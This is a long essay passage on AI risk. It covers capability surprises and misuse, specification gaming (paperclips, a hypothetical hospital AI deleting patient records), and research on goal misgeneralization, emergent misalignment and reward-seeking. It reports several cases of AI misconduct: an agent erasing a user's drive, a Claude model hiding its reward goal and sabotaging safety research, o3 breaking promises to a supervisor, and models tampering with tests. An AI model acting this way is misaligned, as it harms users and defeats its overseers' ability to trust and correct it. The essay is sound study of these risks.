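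Most participants thought AI would not reach that level until after 2030. But by April 2025, within months of the survey, the researchers and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had matched the top team. According to NTI's *AIxBio Horizon Scan*, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now outperform human experts on the test in the experts' own fields.

This is an unusually clear capability surprise because the experts had forecast when the ability would arrive. The risk was misuse, since they were estimating the chance that people would cause an epidemic.

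The fivefold increase reflects what the experts said they would believe if AI did this well on the test, and the study does not report what they believed once it had. A model that can answer questions about experiments still cannot supply the equipment or practical skill needed to carry them out. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two 2024 studies that compared plans for a biological attack made by groups with only internet access and by groups that also had a language model. Neither study found a significant difference in how workable the plans were, although Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think later evidence makes it plausible that the models will soon be of real help.

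The experts put the yearly risk at 1.25 per cent if AI enabled half of a group of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) and the law required companies that sell synthetic genetic material to screen customers and orders. Both measures are meant to stop a person from getting dangerous help from a model or a supplier.

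### Accidents

A surprising ability can also cause harm when nobody has bad intentions. On 1 March 1954, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo at Bikini Atoll. Its designers predicted an explosion of about 6 megatons, equivalent to 6 million tons of TNT, but it reached 15. They had assumed that lithium-7, which made up most of the lithium in the fuel, would add almost nothing to the explosion, but it contributed a great deal. Radioactive fallout reached inhabited islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died later that year.

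The Castle Bravo bomb was far more powerful than its designers expected, with terrible results, because they had misunderstood the physics. An AI system, unlike a bomb, may have goals, but a surprise about its power does not reveal what those goals are.

AI agents, which carry out tasks by using a computer themselves, have also caused accidents while pursuing the intended goal. In late 2025, a user of Antigravity, Google's programming tool, wanted to clear a project's cache of temporary files. The agent ran the delete command on the whole drive instead of the project's folder and erased the user's files, The Register reported that December. It was apparently trying to delete the cache but got the location wrong. It could do so much damage because its settings let it run commands without asking first.

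The Antigravity accident came from a lack of skill, so it was not a capability surprise. But an unexpected ability could make the same kind of mistake much worse. If an agent can reach computers that its owners thought it could not, it can also delete the wrong files there. Owners who do not know about the ability will have no reason to back up those computers or limit the agent's access to them.

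### The unexpected capabilities problem

Surprises of this kind are the basis of a well-known case for regulation. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, is about the most capable general-purpose models, which may have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. They call one difficulty the "unexpected capabilities problem" because dangerous abilities can appear unpredictably, and developers may miss them both during development and after release. A model's overall performance may improve fairly smoothly with more training compute, while a particular skill appears suddenly. After release, users can also bring out new abilities with better prompts, further training or connections to other software.

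Anderljung and colleagues combine the problem of unexpected abilities with two others. Developers struggle to stop people from misusing a model once it is in use, and models can spread quickly because people can copy or steal them. If a developer discovers a dangerous ability only after a model has spread, it may be too late to withdraw the model. Anderljung and colleagues therefore want standards for assessing risks before release, scrutiny by outside experts and continued monitoring afterwards. They also propose that developers report to regulators, who could have powers to enforce the standards, possibly through licences.

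Their list of dangerous abilities includes evading human control through deception, so they are concerned about misalignment too. But the case for testing does not depend on misalignment. If a model might help an ordinary criminal attack a hospital, a government has reason to want someone to test it before the criminal gets access, even if the model has exactly the goals its developers intended.

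The Mythos case supports this argument. Anthropic discovered the danger before general release, but its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold the model, so another company in the same position might have released it. AISI's results also suggest that testing a model once is not enough, since a later version of the same model completed a simulation that the earlier version could not. This does not show that licensing is the best answer, because licences can protect large companies from competitors, and a test can reassure people without finding the ability that matters. Someone could accept these objections to regulation and still agree that unexpected abilities are a problem.

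### The danger of obedient systems

The numbered argument about surprising abilities leaves open how much harm obedient systems might do through misuse or accident, so the worst outcomes may not require a system that disobeys.

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen thinks systems that pursue their intended goals might do the worst harm of all. He reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares about the danger of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. Nielsen recommended the book and accepted much of its argument. His main objection was that even an obedient superintelligence would be extremely destabilising at best and fatal at worst.

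Nielsen argues in *ASI Existential Risk* (2025) that an artificial superintelligence (ASI) would understand the physical world much better than people do, which would make new technologies possible. Some might be both devastating and easy to make, and Nielsen calls the instructions for making them "recipes for ruin". If such recipes exist, a system that could find them would be dangerous whether it acted on its own or followed orders, because the danger comes from the power its knowledge gives. Nielsen also worries that alignment work makes AI more useful and easier to sell, which speeds up the arrival of systems that could find these recipes.

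The argument depends on whether cheap and devastating technologies exist, which nobody knows. Nuclear weapons are devastating, but they require rare materials and large industrial plants, and future technologies that are as destructive might be similarly hard to build. The argument also depends on whether the same systems would help defenders as much as attackers. Carlini and colleagues expect this to be true eventually in computer security, though they think attackers could have the advantage for a time. Software can be repaired within weeks, but people cannot be protected against a new disease that quickly, so optimism about computer security does not necessarily carry over to biology.

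An obvious reply to Nielsen, that a well-aligned system would refuse to hand over a recipe for ruin, depends on whose goals the system has. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung use the term "alignment target" for the people whose goals a system should share. They discuss the philosopher Simon Friederich's argument that a completely aligned system would, by definition, do whatever its operators wanted. If the target is a small group, everyone outside it has no protection, and a sufficiently powerful system would let the group dominate the rest of humanity. If the target includes everyone whose interests count morally, the argument fails, because nobody is left outside. They conclude that the definition of alignment does not settle whether alignment makes misuse more likely, and that we have to look at the methods developers use.

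The most familiar method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which ones they prefer, and training adjusts the original model to give such answers. Companies use it to make models helpful, honest and harmless. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that helpfulness and honesty also make a model more useful to someone planning an attack, since unhelpful or unreliable instructions pose little threat. Training for harmlessness makes the model less useful to an attacker, but users often get around it with jailbreaks, and anyone able to retrain the model can undo it cheaply.

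People with more access have more ways to misuse a model. Developers can use representation engineering to change a model's internal activity and make it more honest, for example, or less inclined to seek power. The same method can produce the opposite changes. Ordinary users cannot do this to a model on a company's servers, but they can if the company publishes the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Another method, constitutional AI, uses a language model instead of people to judge a model's answers. Its developers acknowledged that this method makes it easier to train AI to behave as its creators intend, even if they intend harm.

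This argument is more convincing when applied to developers and people with a model's weights than to ordinary users. A company can make its model refuse most dangerous requests from customers, as Anthropic tried to do with Fable 5, and refusing them is part of pursuing the goals the company intended. But these refusals do not protect anyone from the company itself, or from someone who steals the weights and retrains the model.

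Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that reducing misalignment need not increase misuse. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power but not reliably enough to carry out a would-be dictator's long, complicated plan. It might also have only limited goals that end when a task is finished. They warn, however, that a partially aligned system could be obedient enough to help with a single catastrophic attack and might still turn on humanity. They also look to other protections, especially good governance, because a developer can use the same training methods to align a system with all of humanity or with a few people who want to rule everyone else.

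## Known instructions with unforeseen results

The most famous story about dangerous AI seems to show that a surprising ability can be enough for a catastrophe. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) describes an AI that manages a factory and whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns the Earth into paperclips, then more and more of the universe. Its builders know its goal because they chose it, and only its power seems to surprise them. Yet the paperclip maximizer is the standard example of misalignment, not of misuse or accident.

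An earlier version of the story is easier to deal with than the factory version. In Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), well-meaning programmers gave the AI its paperclip goal by making "a big mistake" in designing its goal system. Nobody in that version wanted an AI devoted to paperclips, so its goal was a surprise too.

### From the bottle factory to King Midas

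The mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, rejected the idea that machines must stay under control because they output only what people put in. Programs that learned to play checkers could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of practice, using tactics nobody had foreseen. Wiener imagined a learning machine that decides when to launch nuclear weapons. Its programmers would have to train it on war games, because enough experience of real wars would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points and sacrifice the nation. The programmers would know the rules they had written, but not which strategies scored well under them.

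In Wiener's other example, the machine uses no clever strategy. The owner of an automated bottle factory programs it for maximum output and goes bankrupt with a stock of bottles nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner knew the instruction and roughly how the factory would carry it out, but overlooked that the instruction took no account of demand. Wiener compared such machines to the talisman in "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it from the factory whose machinery has just killed his son. Wiener concluded that if we cannot stop a machine in time, we had better be sure that its purpose is the one we want and not "merely a colorful imitation of it".

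Yudkowsky (2008), in *Magical Categories*, criticised Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal to have simple machines learn to recognise happiness from people's faces, voices and body language, and then to build what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI might fill the galaxy with molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than people do, so tiny pictures would not fool it.

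Yudkowsky answered that the AI need not be fooled. Suppose its designers train it on pictures, labelling smiles as positive and frowns, cats and boats as negative. One possible concept of a smile includes the molecular faces and another excludes them. Both fit every label, so the pictures do not determine which one the AI will learn. We reject the molecular faces because of what we want the concept for, which is not in the data. Hibbard's designers would know their examples and labels, but not how the AI would classify things they had never imagined.

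Yudkowsky added that even a perfect concept of a human smile would not be enough. While the AI was weak, it could produce smiles only by pleasing its programmers, so it would seem to work well. Once it was powerful enough, it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles.

Bostrom later named this pattern "perverse instantiation", in which a system achieves the goal its programmers specified, but in a way that violates what they meant. In his example, programmers give a superintelligence the goal "Make us smile", and it paralyses people's facial muscles so that they beam constantly. The programmers know the exact wording of the goal, but when they wrote it they were thinking of the ways people usually make each other smile.

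Adding a limit to the goal does not necessarily help. Katja Grace explains Bostrom's reasoning in *Superintelligence 12* (2014), her reading group notes on his book. An AI whose only goal is to make ten paperclips may never stop, because after making ten it can always use more resources to become slightly more certain that there are ten. Its designers know its goal, but not how many resources it will use to check the count.

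The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls this "the old King Midas problem", according to the Future of Life Institute. Midas wished that everything he touched would turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Russell (2014) explains in *Of myths and moonshine* that if an objective depends on only some features of the world, a system that optimises it will often push the other features to extreme values, which is disastrous if we care about one of them.

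In a passage from his 2019 book *Human Compatible* that Thorstad quotes in full, Russell imagines asking a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within hours the system has read all the medical literature and thought of millions of compounds that might work. Within weeks it has given every living person several kinds of tumour, because this is the fastest way to test the compounds. The designers know the goal and have an excellent reason for wanting it, but they do not know that the system gives no weight to the people it experiments on, or that it can experiment on everyone.

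*Human Compatible* (Russell, 2019) also gives an example involving much weaker systems. Social media companies design algorithms to maximise the chance that users will click on what they see. Russell argues that besides showing people things they already like, such an algorithm learns to change their preferences so that their clicks become easier to predict, which can mean making their politics more extreme. He blames this for the resurgence of fascism, among other things, though the example does not depend on so large a claim. The designers knew what they were maximising, but had not considered that changing the user was one way to do it.

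### Two senses of foreseeing a goal

These designers all foresee the system's goal in the weak sense that they know the instruction. They foresee it in a stronger sense only if they know how the system ranks every outcome it could bring about. Bostrom describes a programmer who wants an AI to promote happiness and must find a utility function, a rule that gives each possible outcome a score. The AI will act on those scores rather than on the programmer's idea of happiness.

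Suppose a hospital has 1,200 people on its waiting list and tells an AI system to shorten it. The system scores each outcome by how many names have left the list. At first, it can arrange treatment for at most 50 patients, by filling cancelled appointments. Then it discovers how to edit the patient database, which the engineers thought it couldn't do, and it can now delete 1,000 records instead. The hospital would score outcomes by adding a point for each patient treated and subtracting one for each patient removed without treatment.

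| What the system does | Names left on the list | System's score | Hospital's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Treats 50 patients | 1,150 | 50 | 50 |
| Deletes 1,000 records | 200 | 1,000 | −1,000 |

Without database access, the system can only do nothing or treat 50 patients. It scores both options exactly as the hospital does, so nothing in its behaviour suggests a difference. Once it has access, it deletes the records because it scores that at 1,000 and treating the patients at only 50.

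The new ability gave the system another option but did not change its ranking of outcomes. If asked on the first day whether the system ranked deleting 1,000 records above treating 50 patients, the engineers would have wrongly said no. The capability surprise revealed a goal surprise, because the engineers had misunderstood the ranking since the system was switched on.

A system with the hospital's scores could have made the same discovery about the database and gone on treating patients. The engineers would not have had to worry that it would prefer an empty list to healthy patients, though they would still have had to worry that a thief might use it to get at the records or that it might damage the records by mistake.

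The paperclip maximizer fits the same account, with one complication. If its makers really mean "as many as possible", the instruction contains the whole ranking, because more paperclips are always better, whatever else is lost. In principle they could have worked out that the AI would prefer a planet of paperclips to a planet of people. But someone who runs a paperclip factory presumably means as many as the business can sell, and would be astonished by that preference. (Designers might also know about the ranking and assume that the worst options will stay out of reach. The goal then surprises nobody, but it is still not the one they wanted.)

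### Is every bad result a goal surprise?

This solution may look too convenient, because if we can explain any disaster by saying the system must have had a bad ranking, no disaster could count against the claim about surprising abilities.

But 1,000 records could disappear for other reasons. The system might have misidentified them as duplicates, or a manager who had to meet a target might have ordered the deletion, in which case we can find the order. To test whether the system made a mistake, we can tell it that the records belong to real patients. If its goals are what the hospital intended, it should try to restore them, whereas a system whose only goal is a shorter list will leave them deleted. So we do not have to infer the ranking from the harm alone.

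The account can also be tested. If the system's ranking favoured deletion all along, the system should choose deletion in a convincing simulation before it has access to the real database. Suppose it instead repeatedly treats the simulated patients, without detecting the simulation, and starts to prefer deletion only after it gains the real ability. The new ability would then seem to have changed its goals rather than revealed them. A few such cases would show that the waiting-list explanation is sometimes wrong. If they were common, discoveries about a system's abilities would also be important evidence about its goals.

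A counterexample to the numbered argument itself would be a misalignment catastrophe caused by a system whose ranking its developers had known and wanted. Such a case is hard to describe without contradiction, because misaligned behaviour is unintended by definition. The nearest candidate may be what Bostrom calls a false utopia, a future that looks desirable now but permanently lacks something essential to human flourishing. Developers might understand exactly what their system will bring about and be terribly wrong to want it. The system would not be misaligned on Carlsmith's definition, so the argument survives. But the example shows that knowing a system's goals are the ones its developers foresaw and intended may be little reassurance.

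In practice, nobody can list every outcome a powerful system could bring about, let alone check how the system ranks them. In the strong sense, then, developers never completely foresee a real system's goals. Any unexpected ability may add options whose ranking they have not checked, so they have good reason to re-examine the system's goals after a capability surprise, though the surprise does not show what they will find.

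Designers may not need to know how a system ranks all its options. It might be enough to know that it ranks any action that would disable its human overseers below stopping to ask for help. Carlsmith likewise does not require an aligned system to share all its designers' values. We do not expect a cleaning robot, for example, to know its owner's views on politics or romantic partners. A system could shut down or ask for guidance when it meets a situation its designers did not intend it to handle.

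Describing AI systems as ranking outcomes also makes them sound more consistent than they may be. Thorstad notes that it may not be obvious that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising them. If a system has no settled preference between treating patients and deleting records, a new ability cannot expose a hidden ranking of the two.

### Unlimited ability and intent alignment

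What a system "could" bring about depends on how much ability we assume it has. Yudkowsky has proposed an "omnipotence test", under which an AI should stay aligned, or at least fail safely, even if it suddenly knew every fact and could bring about any outcome it chose. The waiting-list system fails this test on its first day, long before it can edit the database.

Carlsmith declines to define alignment this way. He doubts that there is a single answer to what an omnipotent version of himself would be like, let alone an omnipotent Coca-Cola company. He asks instead how the system, with the abilities it actually has, would respond to any physically possible input. If we want to know whether it would stay aligned after an improvement, he thinks we should specify the improvement, such as a particular kind of retraining.

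On this approach, whether the waiting-list system counts as aligned depends on how it could get into the database. If an email containing a staff password would be enough, the system was never fully aligned, because there was always a possible input that would lead it to delete the records. Carlsmith would still call it "practically aligned" if no such email was ever going to arrive. If it could get in only after engineers had retrained it, he would treat the change as a separate problem, though one the engineers should worry about before they start retraining.

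Here I follow Carlsmith and count only the outcomes a system could bring about with its actual abilities, including abilities nobody has discovered yet.

Paul Christiano's idea of "intent alignment" is a way to avoid specifying the whole ranking. As Carlsmith explains it, an AI is intent aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants it to do, under that description. Suppose someone wants apples. An AI whose only goal is to produce apples may be useful, but it will keep producing them even if the person decides that oranges would be better. An intent-aligned AI acts on its best guess about which fruit the person wants.

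If the hospital's system were intent aligned, then once it had database access it would try to work out whether the managers wanted the records deleted. It might guess wrong, but the managers could correct it by telling it what they wanted. Russell has proposed a similar approach, in which a machine is uncertain about its true objective and therefore more willing to defer to people.

The difficulty is giving an AI the goal of doing what people want, rather than the goal of producing something that usually accompanies doing so. In 2004 Hibbard revised his proposal so that expressions of human agreement would help define happiness. Yudkowsky replied that the AI might then make endless copies of something that resembled programmers saying "Yes, that's happiness!" An AI whose goal is to get signs of approval will look intent aligned as long as doing what people want is the easiest way to get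 them.

### Understanding a wish and sharing it

Thorstad thinks the cancer example relies on a doubtful assumption about how future systems will receive their goals. He accepts that goals can go badly wrong if people have to turn them into simple rules, such as maximising the time people spend watching videos. He gives small examples of this, including an agent that was rewarded for keeping down the number of visibly dry tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head. But he argues that we cannot just assume a superintelligent system would understand morality or human instructions so badly that people would have to give it such rules. GPT-4o, for instance, refused to give everyone tumours even though his cancer instruction did not forbid it.

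Bostrom anticipated a version of this reply. In Grace's summary, the objection is that such an intelligent AI would surely know what we meant. Bostrom agrees that it would, but points out that its goal is to make us smile, not to do what we meant when we gave it that goal. Similarly, the hospital's system might still delete records even if it could explain why doing so defeats the purpose of a waiting list.

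This rejoinder shows that a system can understand what people intend without caring about it, but not that this usually happens. Thorstad's argument still makes the crudest stories less plausible, because a system that can interpret ordinary language does not need someone to reduce its purpose to a single number. However, a system could still interpret most instructions sensibly but pursue a slightly wrong version of something important.

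Nate Soares describes such a system in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer* (2023). It cares about "making people happy", and during training it tells jokes, buys flowers and listens to people's troubles. When it becomes more capable, it locks each person in a heavily defended cell and pumps them full of opiates. Its concept of happiness matched ours only while it was too weak to reach situations where the two differ.

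Soares contrasts this case with an AI that behaves just as well in training but was never trying to make people happy. Training gave it a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, that happened to produce kind behaviour when balanced in a certain way. When the AI becomes more capable, that balance is lost, and it spends most of the universe's resources on things that involve little happiness.

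Soares worries that people who confuse these problems will dismiss both as a "skill issue" that a smarter AI would solve by working out what we mean. He expects a sufficiently capable AI to know that drugging everyone does not count as happiness. He thinks the hard part is getting the AI to pursue the concept it understands.

One reader replied that the two AIs have the same problem, a wrong goal, and differ only in how tidy that goal is. I think this is largely right about surprise, since both AIs had the harmful goals before they had the power to act on them. But the difference matters to anyone trying to find the problem in advance. If an AI has one mistaken concept of happiness, testers who think of the right case can find the mistake by asking it to compare an ordinary life with a cell full of opiates. If it has a mixture of goals, they also have to work out which goal will guide its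 actions when it becomes more powerful.

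## Goals that training produces and nobody chose

Nobody wrote down the goals of the two AIs in Soares's example. In most of the older stories, someone chose an instruction and overlooked what it would permit. But developers of modern AI systems mainly reward good behaviour, and a system's goals are a by-product of whatever adjustments produced that behaviour. One version of the catastrophe argument starts from this fact. It relies on the system's goals being a surprise, so it would be just as strong if every ability arrived when predicted.

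### Why good behaviour leaves goals open

During training, a grader (a person, a second model or a program that runs tests) scores what the system does. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The scores depend only on behaviour, so if an AI paints a barn red, the grader can check the colour but not the AI's reason for painting it.

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses the example of an AI that learns to paint a barn red to explain why training may not give an AI the goals its developers wanted. The AI might end up caring about red barns, or it might care instead about moving its arm smoothly, getting approving looks from the owner or seeing bright colours. As long as the owner is there and provides red paint, all these motives lead to a red barn and earn the same score, so the scores can't be used to tell them apart. Which motive the AI develops must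 depend on something else, such as which was easiest to build from what the system already contained.

The motives lead to different behaviour when circumstances change, even if each AI remains just as good at painting. Suppose the owner goes away and leaves a pot of red paint and a pot of bright orange. An AI that cares about red barns carries on as before. One that wants approving looks may stop, since nobody is there to give them, and one that likes bright colours may use the orange.

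Developers can add such cases to the training, for example by leaving the AI alone with both pots and marking it down for an orange barn. This would help with any difference they think of and can detect. A motive that concerns the grader itself is harder to train away. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) points out that whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a model that wants to satisfy its grader behaves identically to one that wants what its developers want.

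The terms for this problem were coined before there was much evidence of it. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (Hubinger et al., 2019) considers what happens if training produces a system that itself searches for ways to reach some objective. It calls such a system a mesa-optimizer, and calls the problem of matching the system's objective to the one that training rewards "inner alignment". Rewarding the right objective is a separate problem, "outer alignment". Carlsmith's 2021 report similarly distinguishes problems with proxies from problems with search. Even if designers reward exactly what they want, training is a search for a system that behaves well, and it may find one that behaves well for some other reason.

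### The evolution analogy

In *You Don't Get What You Train For*, the fourth chapter of their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training produces goals nobody chose. Their main example is natural selection, which favoured whatever helped human ancestors pass on their genes but did not produce people who want above all to do so. Most people showed little interest when sperm and egg banks gave them a chance to have hundreds of offspring, though many will stand in long queues for a video game.

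*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another page of the supplement, uses squirrels to explain how this happens. A squirrel that hid nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed would have to understand winter, food and mating, and how they are connected. Squirrels had to survive winters long before they could have evolved a brain capable of this, but mutation could produce a simple urge to hide nuts. Similarly, a taste for sugar was easier to evolve than a concept of nutrition, and it led people to nourishing food until they learned to make junk food.

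The analogy is meant to show that a process can select strongly for one result and still produce a mind that wants something else, and why people might not notice until the mind has new options. Junk food became a problem without any change in human tastes. The hospital's waiting-list system followed the same pattern when it got into the database, except that someone had chosen its score.

Yudkowsky and Soares also ran an online poll asking people whether they would pay a dollar to have a million children around the world each be born with one of their chromosomes. They count this as the genetic equivalent of about 21,739 children of one's own (1,000,000 ÷ 46). Nearly half of more than 1,500 people said no. The offer came from "a shady superbeing" in an alley, and Yudkowsky and Soares advise readers not to take the result too seriously.

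The closest parallel Yudkowsky and Soares give in AI is flattery. The data used to train chatbots does not clearly separate helping people from getting them to say they were helped. Yudkowsky and Soares think models have learned something closer to the second goal, an impulse to flatter that does real damage when a user is at risk of psychosis. This part of the argument requires only that the training data fit two goals equally well.

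In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025), Carlsmith reduces the book's case to a few steps. Current methods will give AIs a mix of strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training. Such an AI would most want a world that people would consider almost worthless. A superintelligent AI could take over and create that world, so any superintelligence built by current methods will do so.

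The first two steps are about goals. Ability enters at the third, and the book assumes it from the outset because the argument is about what a superintelligence would do. A capability surprise might make superintelligence arrive sooner, but no step depends on one. This version of the argument therefore includes a premise about goals that a capability surprise alone doesn't supply, and that premise needs to be defended.

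### Game-playing agents

The earliest demonstrations used simple agents in video games. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on levels where a coin always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent still ran to the right, although its reward had come from collecting the coin. Thorstad describes another of their agents, which learned to open chests with keys. In levels with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. In an experiment by Rohin Shah and colleagues the same year, an agent learned to harvest trees where they were plentiful. In a new environment, it chopped trees down as fast as it could and deforested the area.

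These are cases of goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training. The coin agent could still run and jump through a level, but it went to the wrong place. This may not have surprised the researchers, who designed the new levels to distinguish between the possible goals. The agents are therefore better evidence that a system can score well in training with the wrong goal than that experienced developers will fail to suspect one.

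### Emergent misalignment

One result with language models did surprise people. In February 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and others reported that a small amount of bad training in one narrow area could make a model behave badly in many others, which they called emergent misalignment. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke et al., 2026) describes the experiment and its follow-ups. The researchers trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. Then they asked eight open questions unrelated to code, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world, and had GPT-4o judge the answers. The original model gave no misaligned answers, while the retrained one gave them about 20 per cent of the time. Its outputs included claims that AI should enslave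 humans, praise for Nazi ideology and advice to a user who was tired of a husband to consider a hitman.

The control experiments help to separate goals from skill. Models trained on secure code did not become misaligned. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did so, but did not misbehave more broadly. When models trained on the same insecure code but the user in the training examples had asked for it, for example for teaching, the misalignment mostly disappeared. This last comparison matters most here because skill was about as constant as an experiment of this kind allows. Both sets of models learned to write the same code, but only one became broadly misaligned.

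Before publishing, the team showed researchers a long list of possible experimental results, including the real ones, and asked how surprising each would be. According to a thread by Evans that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *On Emergent Misalignment*, the researchers found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026) refers to a pre-registered survey of experts that failed to predict the result, apparently the same one. In 80,000 Hours' *Owain Evans on emergent misalignment, evil AI personas, and subliminal learning* (2026), Evans described it more modestly as "a little survey", but he knew of no theory that had predicted the result. The team found it by accident, when a model they had trained for another project reported that it was poorly aligned with human values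 and they checked.

Like the biosecurity experts' forecasts, the survey records what people expected before they knew the answer, but it covers dispositions rather than abilities. It is less clear that the surprise was about a goal. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and "non-goal-directed", and distinguish it from goal misgeneralization. On Dennett's account, a system with a goal moves towards the same state from many starting points. The retrained GPT-4o gave mostly ordinary answers and occasionally appalling ones, which looks more like bad character than the pursuit of a goal.

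A later Anthropic experiment, which Evans described in the same interview, produced behaviour closer to a plan. The researchers trained a Claude model to code roughly as the company trains its other models, but some of the exercises allowed cheating. The model learned to cheat and then developed bad behaviours unrelated to code. When a user asked about its goals, it wrote in its reasoning that its real goal was to get as much reward as possible, then replied that it wanted to be a helpful assistant. When the researchers used it on a real codebase for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work.

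Evans's tentative explanation shows how something other than the scores can determine which disposition a model acquires. Generally bad characters are much more common in human writing than characters who are malicious about Python and kind about everything else, so training can reach a generally bad disposition more easily. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy* supports this idea with measurements in which the broad solution was more stable and more efficient than the narrow one. Yudkowsky, who had not predicted the result, called it possibly the best AI news of 2025 so far. If a model's good qualities are linked so that damaging one damages the rest, then training in some of them may strengthen the others too, at least for a while.

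Weaker models trained on insecure code hardly showed the effect, while the rate rose to about 50 per cent in the stronger GPT-4.1. Evans suspects that a model must understand why it is wrong to give a trusting beginner flawed code before training on such code can affect its behaviour more broadly. If so, a more capable model may learn a broader and worse lesson from the same data. This is some evidence that ability and disposition are linked, though in these experiments the effect required bad training data.

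Other researchers think emergent misalignment is less mysterious than it has been made to sound. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) used the original model's internal activity to measure how close 822 test prompts were to the harmful training data. Closer prompts tended to get more evil answers after training, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and data. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, without changing the content cut the misalignment by about half on average. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that in some tests a few good examples undid the misalignment almost at once, and suggests that part of the effect may come from superficial features of the data.

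These findings weaken the claim that one bad lesson corrupts a whole model, but the original result was still a surprise. Li and colleagues can predict which prompts will bring out the worst answers, but someone first had to discover that training on bad code produces such answers at all. Their work also suggests that surprises about goals may become less common as the science improves, just as better forecasts would reduce surprises about capabilities.

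### Siding with the grader

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, looked for the motive that is hardest for ordinary training to remove. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. To measure this, they trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos, news articles and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewarded one thing and the developers or users wanted another, while the other copy learned the reverse. They then gave both copies the same task and checked whose preference each followed.

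They first checked the method on models they had deliberately trained to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. It usually identified which of these a model was trained to please, though it did poorly with the user-pleasing model on three of four tests. They then applied it to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a single training run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

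In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a file-editing tool. It then faced a coding task that it could finish only by using that tool. The table shows how often an early and a late version of the model broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
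| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

When the late version believed the grader rewarded honesty, it kept its word more often than the early version did, so it was not simply more dishonest. Its beliefs about what the grader rewarded had come to influence its behavior more. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, showed a similar pattern.

The training run was meant to make o3 more capable, so later versions might simply have been better at absorbing the invented documents. In that case, they should also have become more responsive to conflicts that did not involve the grader. The researchers tested this with harmless coding-style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and invented European regulations, while the results of conflicts among those other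 three changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues examined several other explanations, including longer reasoning, and found none that accounted for the change.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, rewarded two of its models for getting code past automatic tests, and they learned to tamper with the tests. On one question of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one model and from 2 to 15 in the other.

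The o3 result still comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks, and the invented documents may have changed the models in ways nobody intended. It was also not much of a surprise. Developers did not want models to be motivated to please whoever gives the reward, but some of them foresaw it. Researchers had suspected for years that reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, would push models in this direction, and this team set out to test that hypothesis.

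### Is the argument only an analogy?

Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2025), the founders of the company Mechanize, think Yudkowsky and Soares offer little except stories. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, they count about 800 words of dialogue between aliens and more than 1,400 words about an imaginary AI called Mink in the chapter on training, and find almost no research on real systems there. They also reject the comparison between training and evolution, because natural selection can change only an animal's genes, which hold very little of what its brain will contain, whereas training adjusts every number in the network directly. They think a child's upbringing is a better comparison. Someone who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.

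*selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes comparing gradient descent to breeding, where somebody chooses the traits, instead of to natural selection. Carlsmith adds that evolution could not have made early humans care about genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. Developers train AI models on an enormous amount of human writing before training them to be helpful, so the models already have concepts of helpfulness and honesty that the later training can use.

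Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate some of this in the book's supplement. They say that squirrels are only one example of how things could go wrong, and that any method of growing a superintelligence will run into its own complications, including some with no parallel in biology. This is a fair defence of using an analogy, but in making it they give up much of what the analogy was supposed to prove. If training differs from evolution in the ways that matter, human history shows that unintended goals are possible but provides very little evidence of how likely they are.

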